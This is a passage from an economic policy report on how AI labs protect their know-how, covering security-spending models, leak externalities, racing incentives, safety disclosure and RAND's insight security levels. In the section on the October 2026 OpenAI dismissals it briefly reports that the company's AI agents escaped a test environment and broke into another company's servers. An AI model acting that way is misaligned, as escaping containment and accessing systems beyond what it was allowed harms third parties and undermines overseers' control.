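The best spending is now the *z* that makes *z*/10 + 1 equal to √(50 × (1 − *q*)). When *q* is 0.5, this is √25, or 5, so the first lab spends $40 million instead of $61 million. Its own chance of a leak rises from 7% to 10%, and the chance that the secret leaks from at least one of the labs is 55%.

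If both labs face the same costs and losses and each chooses its best response to the other, each spends about $58 million and has a 7.3% chance of a leak. The second lab then reduces the first lab's spending by less than 5%, compared with a one-third reduction if the second lab leaks half the time.

| Chance that the other lab leaks the secret | First lab's best spending ($ millions) |
|---|---|
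| 0% | 61 |
| 7% | 58 |
| 25% | 51 |
| 50% | 40 |
| 75% | 25 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 98% or more | 0 |

The first lab spends less on security when more labs have the secret. If each of the other labs has a 50% chance of leaking it, the first lab spends $15 million when there are three others and nothing when there are six. If each has only a 7% chance, the first lab still spends about $49 million when there are five others.

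Even two careful labs spend less on security than would be best for them both, because neither takes into account the protection its spending gives the other. When each spends $58 million, the secret leaks 14% of the time. If they could agree on a joint plan, they would each spend $87 million, cut the risk to 10% and be $12 million better off, even after the extra spending.

These examples keep the first lab's loss at $1 billion. In practice, a secret that a competitor already has is probably worth less, which weakens the incentive further. But a second leak can still do damage if it reaches someone the first did not, so a lab still has some reason to protect a secret that others have leaked.

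#### Baggage and computer viruses

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) analysed the same difficulty using airlines. An airline can check the bags it accepts from its own passengers, but a bomb may arrive in a bag transferred from another airline. In one example, a disaster costs 1,000, and an airline without baggage checks has a 20% chance of accepting a bomb that explodes on its own plane. Checks cost 185 and remove that risk. A partner airline that doesn't check bags adds a 10% risk, which the first airline's checks cannot remove.

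| | Other airline checks bags | Other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to this airline if it checks bags | 185 | 285 |
| Cost to this airline if it does not | 200 | 280 |

If the other airline checks its bags, this one should too. If the other does not, this one saves 5 by not checking either. Both outcomes are stable because neither airline gains by changing its policy alone, but each airline is better off when both invest.

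The earlier example has only one stable outcome because the labs can choose any level of spending, rather than all or nothing. A lab with a lax competitor cuts its security budget but doesn't eliminate it. Deciding whether to build an isolated facility is more like the airlines' choice, and two labs could both go without one because each expected the other not to build.

Kunreuther and Heal also found that the benefit of security depends on how damage spreads. A bomb can destroy only one plane, so even with very many unprotected airlines, the expected damage from transferred bags is at most 63% of the possible loss. But a virus on one computer can infect every other computer on the network, so the benefit of protecting one more computer falls towards zero as the number of unprotected computers grows. A leaked secret is more like the virus, because a single publication ends the secrecy for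 every lab relying on it.

#### Does the least careful lab decide?

In Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the outcome depends on how the parties' efforts combine. If safety depends on the smallest effort (the weakest link), the party with the lowest benefit relative to its cost sets the level for everyone, because nobody gains by doing more. If safety depends on the total effort, the party with the highest benefit relative to its cost does all the work.

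When several labs hold the same secret, a patient and well-informed thief looks for the lab with the poorest security. This is the weakest-link case, and the other labs' extra spending is wasted. Secrets can also leak through accidents and conversations at any lab, so a careful lab still lowers the overall risk, as in the $40 million example. A shared supplier's security is closer to the total-effort case, since each lab would benefit from improvements that another paid for.

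Secure neighbours can also reduce a firm's incentive to spend on security. Lelarge studied attacks that spread through a network. If a firm's protection completely blocks attacks from its neighbours, the firm has less reason to buy it once they are secure, because there are fewer attacks to block. If the protection only partly blocks these attacks, secure neighbours can make it more worthwhile, at least while few firms have it. A secret shared between labs is more like the second case, because a lab's own security doesn't stop another lab from leaking it.

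When each lab has different secrets, good security at one may push thieves towards the others. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a burglar choosing among identical houses. If a thief picks one of four labs at random, each has a 25% chance of being the target, but if one is visibly too well protected to attack, the chance for each of the others rises to 33%. Those labs then have more reason to improve their defences. When all four labs have the same secret, visible protection at one achieves much less, because the thief can steal the secret from another.

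### What the basic model leaves out

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* that a defender who moves money towards the routes attackers have used can eventually do about as well as one who knew the whole system in advance and chose the best fixed plan. But the defender must see the attacks, survive each of them and be free to move its budget. A lab therefore cannot learn this way from an intruder who copies messages without leaving a trace.

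The lab may then underestimate its vulnerability. If it notices only one theft in five, it may put its initial risk at 10% when the true figure is 50%. In the example, it would spend about $22 million and think it had reduced the risk to 3%, when the true risk was 16%. Even after subtracting what it saved on security, its expected losses would be $48 million higher than if it had spent the best amount.

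Security also slows research, and that loss doesn't appear in the security budget. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that lost speed is the main cost of security. When a lab restricts who can see its code and methods, fewer people can help solve a problem. Employees also object to even ordinary measures, such as having to use a company phone. If every dollar of direct spending in the example also cost the lab two dollars in delayed research, the lab would cut its direct spending to $31 million, a third of the total cost of its security, and accept a 12% risk.

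Spending can't close some routes. Gordon and Loeb account for this by splitting the risk into a part that spending can reduce and a part that it can't. Of the 50% risk in the example, 30 percentage points might come from researchers who leave with the idea in their heads. The lab would then spend $35 million to reduce the other 20 points, and the total risk would still be 34%. The lab would spend less than in the original example, even though its expected loss without extra security is the same, because the amount worth spending depends on how much of the loss it can prevent.

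It may not be worth spending anything to protect very exposed information. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas, protection becomes extremely expensive as vulnerability approaches 100%. With a potential loss of $400,000 and α at 0.00001 per dollar, a firm should spend only if its vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range the information is safe enough, and above it the money achieves too little. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company's plan to sell one of its divisions, where so many people know about the plan that keeping it secret would cost too much. A one-sentence training trick that every researcher uses may be similar. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of labs' algorithmic secrets would be too costly, and he would put the most effort into protecting model weights.

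Labs also learn from one another's leaks, so a security measure is worth less to a lab if it also reduces what the lab learns from competitors. A firewall doesn't have this drawback, but a ban on researchers discussing their work with competitors' staff does. If such a ban would prevent $20 million of expected losses but deprive the lab of $15 million worth of useful information, its net value would be only $5 million. The lab might well lose more than that if researchers who resented the ban left.

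Finally, the basic model treats the threat as fixed, but real attackers respond to incentives. Varian considers an attacker and a defender who each choose how hard to try. The attacker gives up if the ratio of its cost of effort to its potential gain is higher than the ratio of the defender's cost of effort to its potential loss. Otherwise the defender has to do everything it can, and the attacker keeps trying. If effort costs both sides the same, a thief gives up when it stands to gain less than the lab would lose.

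This makes the comparison between rivals' gains and the lab's losses relevant to security after all. In the earlier example of two competing labs, the rival's motive to steal the know-how would be stronger than the lab's motive to protect it if the know-how gave only a small cost advantage, and weaker if the advantage were large. A foreign government may value the know-how for reasons unrelated to either lab's profits, so it may keep trying when a commercial rival would stop.

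### Leaders and followers

A lab at the frontier usually has more to lose from a leak than one that is catching up. The leaders already know much of what a follower knows, so they would learn little from a leak at the follower. With the same security costs as before, the best amount to spend depends on how much the lab itself would lose from a leak.

| Lab's own loss from a leak | Best spending | Remaining chance of a leak |
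|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Nothing | 50% |
| $100 million | $12 million | 22% |
| $1 billion | $61 million | 7% |
| $4 billion | $131 million | 3.5% |

If the potential loss is four times as large, it justifies only about twice the spending, because a lab takes the cheapest and most effective measures first. If losing one of Dario Amodei's "$100 million secrets" would cost a lab that much, each secret would justify about $12 million of protection on its own.

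Suppose a leader and a follower have the same secret, and a leak would cost the leader $1 billion and the follower $100 million. If each spends the amount that is best for itself, the leader spends $52 million and the follower $11 million, and the secret gets out about 30% of the time. Most of that risk comes from the follower. One more dollar spent on security at the follower would save the leader about $10, while one more dollar at the leader would save it only $1. The leader would therefore gain by paying for the follower's security, if it could make sure the follower spent the money well.

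Measures that stop know-how from flowing in either direction also suit leaders better than followers, because a follower that cut its researchers off from the rest of the field would lose access to ideas that could help it catch up. Followers that release their models' weights have less to protect, since anyone can study the models, though they may still keep their training methods secret.

However, a big, leading company may lose almost nothing if its secret reaches a start-up with few complementary assets, such as chips and customers. A small lab may depend entirely on one discovery. Gordon and Loeb's model assumes that a firm cares only about its average loss, but a start-up that would go bankrupt after a leak has reason to spend more than the model suggests.

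### Would a lab move first?

In *Why Security Comes First*, Brundage argues that labs will not protect their technology well enough without strong outside pressure. A lab may never discover a theft, and if it does, the public may never hear of it, so the lab's reputation may not suffer. Much of the harm from poor security also falls on people outside the lab. And a lab that tightens its security much more than its competitors do will slow its research and products, giving them an advantage.

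The last part of this argument is strongest when the race is close. Brundage wrote in early 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor in the main contest over large language models. If new security rules delayed a lab's work by a month, it would lose a third of a three-month lead. Brundage adds that a company could not sustain a measure that halved the speed of its research or drove its researchers to a nearby competitor. Most measures have much smaller effects, so labs add them a few at a time.

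A lab has a great deal of its own money at stake. A competitor that obtains a valuable training method can take customers even if nobody finds out about the theft, so a lab that keeps the theft quiet avoids embarrassment but can still lose sales. In the example, the first $10 million of security spending prevents $250 million of the lab's own expected losses, so the investment is worth making even if competitors don't invest. Brundage partly agrees, writing that a major incident could destroy a company's reputation and slow it down badly, but thinks that people plan poorly for such distant harms.

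The two sides are partly talking about different security measures. Suppose a measure would lower a lab's chance of losing a $1 billion secret by five percentage points, a benefit worth $50 million. Adopting it alone would delay the lab's next model by a month and cost it $80 million, mostly in customers lost to competitors, so no lab would act alone. If every lab adopted it at once, none would lose customers to the others, the delay would cost each only $20 million, and each would be $30 million better off.

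This kind of problem can be harder to solve than the airlines' problem, where each airline wants to check its bags once the other does. Here, each lab is tempted to drop the measure and release its model first when all the others have accepted a month's delay.

If the secret were worth $2 billion, the same measure would be worth $100 million and the lab would adopt it alone. The lab would also do so if the measure caused little delay. Brundage's argument therefore applies only weakly to prompt software updates and strong login checks, which are cheap and barely slow research, but much more strongly to strict compartmentalisation and bans on personal devices, which researchers notice every day.

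Competition can also push firms to spend more. In Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on the same AI model generally spend more on preventing failures, such as bad advice to customers, than would maximise their combined profits. A company with fewer failures has lower costs and takes business from the others. The incentive is weaker for stolen know-how, because customers are no worse off when a training method leaks. But customers care about their own data, and a lab that improves its logins and monitoring to reassure them also makes its research harder to steal.

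## Would society be better off if less know-how leaked?

Society gains from fewer leaks when leaks do outsiders more harm than good. Outsiders are everyone except the originating lab, including its rivals and their customers. The balance depends on the know-how. A leaked method for running chatbots more cheaply mostly lowers prices, while a leaked method for making models better at designing weapons could do far more damage than its owner would lose in sales.

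### Adding everyone else to the calculation

Economists often expect firms to underspend on security because part of the damage falls on others. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) makes this argument about cyberattacks and theft in general. Leaks of know-how complicate the argument, because some outsiders benefit.

In the earlier example, the lab would lose *L* = $1 billion from a leak and does best to spend about $61 million on security. Let *H* be the harm to outsiders and *G* their gain. Society's loss from the leak is then *L* + *H* − *G*. Putting this in place of *L* in the earlier formula gives the best spending for society, in $ millions:

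*z* = [√(0.05 × (*L* + *H* − *G*)) − 1]/0.1

| Harm to outsiders | Gain to outsiders | Society's loss from a leak | Best spending for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | None | $4 billion | $131 million |
| $3 billion | $0.8 billion | $3.2 billion | $116 million |
| $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion | $1 billion | $61 million |
| None | $0.8 billion | $0.2 billion | $22 million |
| None | $1 billion or more | None | Nothing |

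The lab spends too little on security exactly when *H* is greater than *G*. At the level of spending that is best for the lab, the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. It also changes the expected result for outsiders by (*H* − *G*)/*L*. Another dollar of security would therefore be worth more to society than it costs if *H* is greater, while the last dollar was worth less than it cost if *G* is greater. This holds for any formula in which each extra dollar of security achieves less than the one before, provided the lab finds some security worth buying.

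Spending too little on security can cost society more than spending too much. If the harm is $3 billion and there is no gain, a lab that spends $61 million instead of $131 million leaves society about $71 million worse off. If there is no harm and the gain is $0.8 billion, spending $61 million instead of $22 million costs society about $22 million.

Outsiders' gains can be large. In the earlier model of two competing labs, when the rival's cost was 40 before the leak, the originating lab lost 400 while the rival and consumers gained 867 between them. At the same ratio, if a lab lost $1 billion, outsiders would gain about $2.2 billion. The harm would have to exceed about $2.2 billion before the lab was spending too little on security, and about $1.2 billion before any security would benefit society.

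The answer also depends on whose gains count. If $0.6 billion of the $0.8 billion goes to a foreign lab and its customers, a government that counts only its own citizens will want spending of about $53 million, not $22 million. If it regards the foreign lab's progress as a threat, it will count some of that gain as harm.

### What outsiders can lose

#### Research that never happens

The calculation so far treats the know-how as already discovered, but a lab that expects leaks may not do the research, as in the earlier two-lab example. Security spending can determine whether it does. Suppose a discovery would earn a lab $1 billion if it stayed secret and nothing if it leaked, and the research costs $850 million. If the lab spends $61 million on security, it expects a profit of $19 million and does the research. If a regulator capped security spending at $22 million, the amount that looks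 best once the discovery exists, the lab would expect to lose $30 million and would drop the project. The cap would save society $22 million if the lab did the research anyway, but would lose society $75 million if it stopped the project.

*H* should therefore include the research that labs don't do because of leaks. This part of the harm is small for a project that would have gone ahead anyway and large for one that is barely profitable. It is also smaller if another lab would soon have made the same discovery.

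#### Misuse

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish know-how that improves AI in general from know-how that improves it in one domain, such as medical reasoning or developing weapons of mass destruction. General techniques are harder to judge because they help with both.

Secrecy usually delays misuse rather than preventing it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls after somebody has demonstrated it, so that more and more people find it worth acquiring. Controls that raise the cost slow this spread for a limited time, which Sytsma thinks governments should use to build defences and to control the other things an attacker needs. For a biological weapon, these might include laboratory equipment and materials.

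The harm from a leak is the damage an attacker does with a capability before it would have had that capability anyway. Suppose a group would cause $4.5 billion of expected damage a year once it had some capability. A leak that gives it the capability eight months early does $3 billion of expected damage, while a leak that gives it the capability one month early does $375 million. The harm is greater if defenders would have used those months to prepare.

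Estimates of this kind are very uncertain because nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance for an event that has never happened. If a $300 billion disaster has a 1% chance of happening, the expected harm is $3 billion, but if the chance is 0.1%, the expected harm is $0.3 billion. With gains of $0.8 billion, the lab spends too little on security in the first case and too much in the second.

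#### National security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expected that by the time anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields, American labs' secrets would be as useful as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. If so, leaking them to China would undo much of the effect of restricting its access to advanced chips.

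The early history of nuclear weapons offers a parallel. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts how the Western Allies tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore, which made it hard for the Soviet Union to produce enough enriched uranium for the simplest kind of bomb. Two spies gave the Soviet Union the design of a plutonium bomb, which avoided this problem. The Allies' attempt to control materials failed partly because they had failed to control information. But the Soviet Union could have built nuclear weapons within a few years without spying, so the theft saved it only a limited amount of time.

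Aschenbrenner also argued that a country should accept some slowdown for security, because it gains a bigger lead by moving at 90% of full speed and keeping its advances secret than by moving at full speed and having a rival steal them at once. Even if only half of its advances would otherwise leak, slowing research by 10% is worthwhile as long as it raises the share that stays secret from 50% to more than 56%.

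The forecast behind the argument is less well supported. Aschenbrenner expected a few American labs to pull far ahead of open-weight models unless their secrets leaked. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind on general ability. The secrets may have leaked, as he feared, or rivals may not have needed them. Security would have preserved a large lead only if leaks were the main reason it disappeared.

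#### Time for caution

A lab with a long lead has time to stop and test a dangerous system, but one that is barely ahead may feel it has to press on. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while one or two months would leave none. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that spying makes competitors more hostile to each other, which also raises the risk of accidents. It concludes that people worried about AI safety may have reason to oppose espionage even if they do not care which lab wins.

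A long lead can also make the followers more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a two-player game in which an unsafe move brought a higher payoff and faster progress, but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe moves. A game can't capture everything that matters to a company, but this result suggests that secrecy could make the leader more careful and its competitors less careful.

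The leader also has to want to slow down. A company that knows it is a year ahead may instead use the year to extend its lead.

### What outsiders can gain

The most certain benefit of a leak is cheaper and better products. Rivals can also stop repeating one another's experiments and build on one another's discoveries. As earlier sections described, American firms' research has on average benefited other firms much more than it has taken business from them.

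The dispute over open-weight models involves many of the same arguments. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argued that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier AI. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Kristian Stout (2026) replies that free substitutes are little threat if customers still pay for the best models, and that if customers stop paying, the best models were not worth the extra price. Stout gives the example of Linux, a free operating system that became the basis for much of the cloud-computing industry.

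Stout's reply overlooks timing. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns an extra $200 million a month while it is ahead, so it needs a five-month lead to pay for itself. If a free equivalent appears after three months, the lab loses $400 million, even though customers gladly paid for the better model. But Linux suggests that companies will keep developing a technology when they can profit from products built on it, so how much investment leaks discourage depends on how much a lab earns from sources other than its lead.

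Stout's point about defence applies better to know-how. Protecting billions of devices from phishing and similar threats has to be cheap, and Stout thinks open models running on the devices themselves may be the only economical way to do it. Know-how that makes small models more capable would help, though attackers could use it too.

Leaks can also prevent one company or country from becoming too powerful. Ted Hall, a physicist, gave American nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union partly for this reason. According to a KGB record quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Hall wanted the Soviet Union to know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. The leak helped create a second nuclear power, but it did not spread power beyond the two governments.

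Leaks of AI know-how have a similar limitation. Only organisations with a great many chips can use a method for very large training runs, so its theft may just replace a monopoly with competition among a few very large organisations. Know-how for improving small models helps many more people, and it reaches more of them when it is published than when it is stolen.

### Would better security make labs race harder?

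Some writers worry that security increases danger by making it more valuable to win the AI race. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers two extremes. If anyone could steal any trained model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and only philanthropists would pay for it. If nobody could steal a model, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate all the others, so everyone would have a strong reason to invest and race. Better security moves the world from the first extreme towards the second.

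The post also notes that, by this argument, nobody should invest much while security is weak, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. This is partly because a lab with chips, customers and another model on the way can earn money even if somebody steals its current one. But if weak security does little to discourage investment, improving it shouldn't increase investment much.

#### From finished models to know-how

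The argument concerns trained models and is weaker for know-how. Suppose the winner is 12 months ahead. A well-equipped rival that steals the model catches up at once, while one that steals the training method still needs perhaps three months to use it. Perfect protection of the model therefore preserves 12 months of the lead, while perfect protection of the method preserves about nine. Protecting the method from a rival with too few chips to use it does not increase the winner's prize.

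Know-how also leaks throughout the race, not only at the end, and each leak speeds up the followers. Better security slows the followers down, and strict measures also slow the lab that adopts them. But fewer leaks also make the prize more valuable, which may lead every lab to buy more chips and hire more researchers. Which effect is stronger depends on how much labs would cut their budgets if they expected their discoveries to leak.

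#### A model of three racing labs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how much the prize could matter. Three labs choose how much computing power to put into more capable AI, from the time AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going faster raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three labs, but improves a lab's chance of commercial leadership.

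A month's delay reduces the total risk by some amount. A racing lab accepts the delay only if that reduction is at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), π is the prize's share of the industry's final value (a half), and κ is how strongly a head start affects the chance of winning (0.075). With three labs this comes to about 8.3%. Under a rule that bound all the labs, any month that reduced the risk by 0.25% or more would be acceptable. Most of the difference comes from the κ term, which reflects each lab's hope of taking the prize from the others.

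| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A head start matters twice as much | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| A head start matters half as much | 29 months | 49% |
| A head start doesn't matter | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% figure comes from another group's scenario, and Gan chose κ so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The table therefore shows how the forces work but is not a forecast. The model doesn't include theft of know-how, but presumably leaks would make a head start matter less and better security would make it matter more.

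In the extreme case, where every lab publishes its discoveries immediately, no lab can get ahead. Each lab takes full account of the danger because its research advances them all. Gan shows that the labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that sharing the prize reduces the incentive to deploy first.

Real leaks fall short of this ideal because they arrive late and reach only some competitors, so labs can still get ahead. Gan points out that even deliberate publication would involve delays, leave some research private and help foreign rivals. The model also assumes that labs which pool their findings advance no faster than a single lab making the same average effort. In practice, three labs that learned all of one another's discoveries would probably each move faster, which would offset some of the benefit.

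The racing argument is a reasonable objection to the idea that more secrecy is always safer, but it is a poor reason to leave know-how unprotected. An accidental or criminal leak helps particular competitors without ending the race. Agreed limits on speed would address the danger more directly.

### Can outsiders check what a secretive lab is doing?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Secrecy can also make races harder to stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can sometimes hold back without government help, because each sees what the other is doing and both fear a disaster that would end their profits. If a firm can hide its latest capabilities until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before the other responds, which makes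 cheating more attractive and mutual restraint harder to maintain.

A lab can reveal what its models can do without revealing how it made them. Toner relied on this distinction when telling the Senate that protecting trade secrets must not become an excuse for withholding information about risk. Toner listed five kinds of information worth disclosing:

- the results of tests of models' abilities and risks
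- the goals that developers train models to pursue
- the reasons developers think their precautions are good enough
- data on how labs use AI internally, including their progress in automating AI research
- employees' reports of dangers to the public

These barely overlap with network designs, training recipes and datasets, which Toner agreed labs should not have to make public. A lab could report more sensitive information only to the government, or let an independent auditor work on its premises under a confidentiality agreement.

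#### When a warning reveals progress

The separation is not complete, because competitors can learn something valuable from a test result. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The warning helped defenders, but it also showed rivals that such a model was possible. Labs react to such news. OpenAI reported that it began work on a famous mathematics problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

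Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, analyses a lab that finds a danger and decides whether to warn people. Suppose a warning is worth $7 million to the lab, and preparing it costs between nothing and $20 million, with every amount equally likely. A rival that speeds up in response costs the lab $6 million if the lab's research is advanced and $2 million if it is not. Suppose also that 60% of labs that find such a danger are advanced, and that a rival gains from speeding up only if it thinks the lab is at least 50% likely to be advanced.

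Ding's formulas then imply that the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. Advanced labs that find a danger report it 20% of the time and other labs 30%, so the labs the public most needs to hear from are less likely to warn it. A subsidy that raised the value of a warning to $10 million would increase these rates to 29% and 43%, but the rival would then speed up after 71% of warnings.

Ding finds that a confidential channel can sharply reduce how often rivals speed up after a public warning, which supports Toner's proposal for confidential reporting. The possibility that rivals will speed up does not make voluntary warnings harmful overall. If a lab's only reward for warning others is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn them only when the protection outweighs the extra danger from a faster rival.

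#### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how hard it can be to separate confidentiality from scrutiny. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

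The three dismissed researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being dismissed, according to the company, over how Korbak had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's servers. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

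Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared. If they shared training methods, OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to object. If they shared only information about risks, OpenAI punished the kind of disclosure that Toner wants to protect by dismissing them. A detailed report on how an AI agent escaped could easily contain both, since investigators may need to know how the lab trained the agent and what software surrounded it.

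Employees who are unsure what they may disclose may say nothing, even when they are allowed to speak. Toner notes that American whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal activity, so they give little protection to someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. A lab could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in advance what an evaluator may see, who may provide it and who decides doubtful cases. It could then restrict access to its training methods without leaving researchers to guess what they may tell an outside investigator.

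## How well do labs protect their know-how, and what have they promised?

Outsiders know little about how well labs protect their know-how. RAND researchers think many labs probably have the ordinary defences that stop amateurs and opportunistic hackers. Stopping a foreign intelligence service would take measures that change how researchers work, whom they talk to and perhaps where they live. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have published security commitments, mostly about model weights. None of the three promises a particular level of protection for know-how, and each makes some commitments depend on what competitors do.

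### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security for know-how, which they call insight security levels (ISLs). Each level corresponds to one of the five classes of attacker in their study. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at level 3 also has everything in levels 1 and 2.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures it adds | Cost to daily research |
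|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Two-step logins, encrypted disks, software that detects intruders | Very small |
| ISL2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, central control of devices, exit procedures for leavers | Small |
| ISL3 | Ten experienced criminals with several months and up to $1 million, or a dishonest employee | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices or removable drives | Noticeable |
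| ISL4 | 100 state-backed specialists with a year and up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, shielded rooms, searches on leaving, travel rules | Large |
| ISL5 | 1,000 state experts with several years and up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, government-standard vetting, no remote work | Changes how the whole organisation works |

RAND had earlier drawn up a matching scale for model weights (WSL1 to WSL5). A lab that wants to protect its know-how also has to protect its weights, since the weights can reveal some of it. But it can aim for different levels on the two scales. A lab that thinks thieves mainly want its models might choose WSL4 for weights and ISL2 for know-how.

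The levels are based on specialists' judgement rather than test attacks. Labs at levels 1 to 4 should "likely" defeat the attackers those levels correspond to, but a lab at level 5 could only "plausibly" claim to defeat most of a leading state's top-priority operations.

Levels 1 and 2 consist mostly of standard good practice. Researchers start to notice the rules at level 3, where they can't use their own laptops for research, software restricts copying and screenshots, and they have to clear their desks of sensitive papers. The lab also screens new employees and watches for unusual behaviour on its systems. Defence contractors work under similar rules, so an ordinary company can manage this level.

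The step up to level 4 is much bigger. Staff with access to the most sensitive know-how must tell the company about personal relationships that might expose them to pressure. They must also take holidays, so that a stand-in might notice anything odd. They can work remotely only from a few approved places, and they cannot use AI coding assistants that send data to an outside company. The lab may also plant slightly different false versions of a secret, so that it can tell who leaked a version that turns up elsewhere.

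Level 5 may require some staff to live on or next to the site. They can discuss the protected know-how only inside approved secure areas, even when a failed system needs fixing.

The specialists whom RAND consulted largely agreed about security levels 1 and 2 but not about the higher ones. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. On the measures that slow research most, those who wanted strong security and those who stressed its expense both accepted that the threat was real and that protection would be expensive. They disagreed about whether a given lab's secrets were worth the expense, which is the calculation in the Gordon-Loeb model.

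### Why compartmentalisation is central

From level 2 of the weights scale upwards, a lab keeps its weights only on servers, never on laptops, which closes off many routes of attack. A lab can't confine know-how to servers, because researchers need to read it, discuss it and build on it, so it can only limit how much of it each person and machine holds.

Restricting each secret to a smaller group of researchers can make it much less likely to leak. For example, a lab might have 1,000 researchers, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking everything they know in a given year. If all of them can read every secret, the chance that any particular secret leaks that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If the lab instead divides its secrets among ten groups of 100 researchers, the chance for each secret falls to 1 − 0.999^100, or less than 10%. The chance that somebody leaks something is still 63%, but a typical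 leak now exposes a tenth of the lab's secrets instead of all of them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show what this means for daily work by returning to the fictional Dr Chen, whose question about a secret training recipe led a colleague to paste the whole recipe into a chat channel. The same request goes differently at each level:

- **ISL1:** The lab encrypts and logs the chat, but Chen can still open the full recipe in a shared archive. So can a thief with any employee's password.
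- **ISL2:** Chen's manager asks the head of the recipe team, who sends a summary that answers the question and leaves out the recipe.
- **ISL3:** The recipe belongs to a compartment with the code name ALPINE. A member of ALPINE writes the summary, and the lab's software records the transfer and raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material before.
- **ISL4:** Two members of ALPINE have to approve the request. The summary carries a hidden marker unique to Chen, and any document Chen bases on it inherits the same restrictions. A hacker who controlled every server in Chen's compartment still couldn't decrypt anything in ALPINE.
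- **ISL5:** Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. An office that handles such requests passes the question on, two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff hand it over on a storage device under a two-person rule.

From level 2 upwards, Chen gets roughly the same answer, but more slowly. The lab benefits greatly, because by level 5 an attacker must run a separate operation against each compartment. Level 3 also makes spying riskier for an insider, since an employee who asks many teams for material leaves a trail.

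The example makes compartmentalisation look a little better than it is, because Chen knows what to ask. Researchers also learn things they had no reason to request, such as that another team has already tried an idea and failed. RAND's researchers acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which makes compartmentalisation especially hard. A lab could therefore lose discoveries as well as time, and nobody could measure the lost discoveries.

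Compartments also do little to protect a technique that can be described briefly and that most of the research staff need to know. A researcher who joins a competitor still takes what they learned in their own compartment.

### Why levels 4 and 5 may need government help

A company can buy encryption and build a soundproof room, but some measures at the top of the scale require powers or expertise that companies don't have. The clearest example is vetting. At level 5, only people with a government security clearance or an equivalent can see the most sensitive know-how. Governments decide who gets a clearance, and they can check records that employers can't.

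A clearance system would also exclude some researchers. In RAND's version, everyone with access holds clearance from a single country, and the lab doesn't routinely share the know-how with foreign staff. American labs employ many researchers from other countries, including China. A lab that required clearance for its best work might have to take some of the people who created that work off the project.

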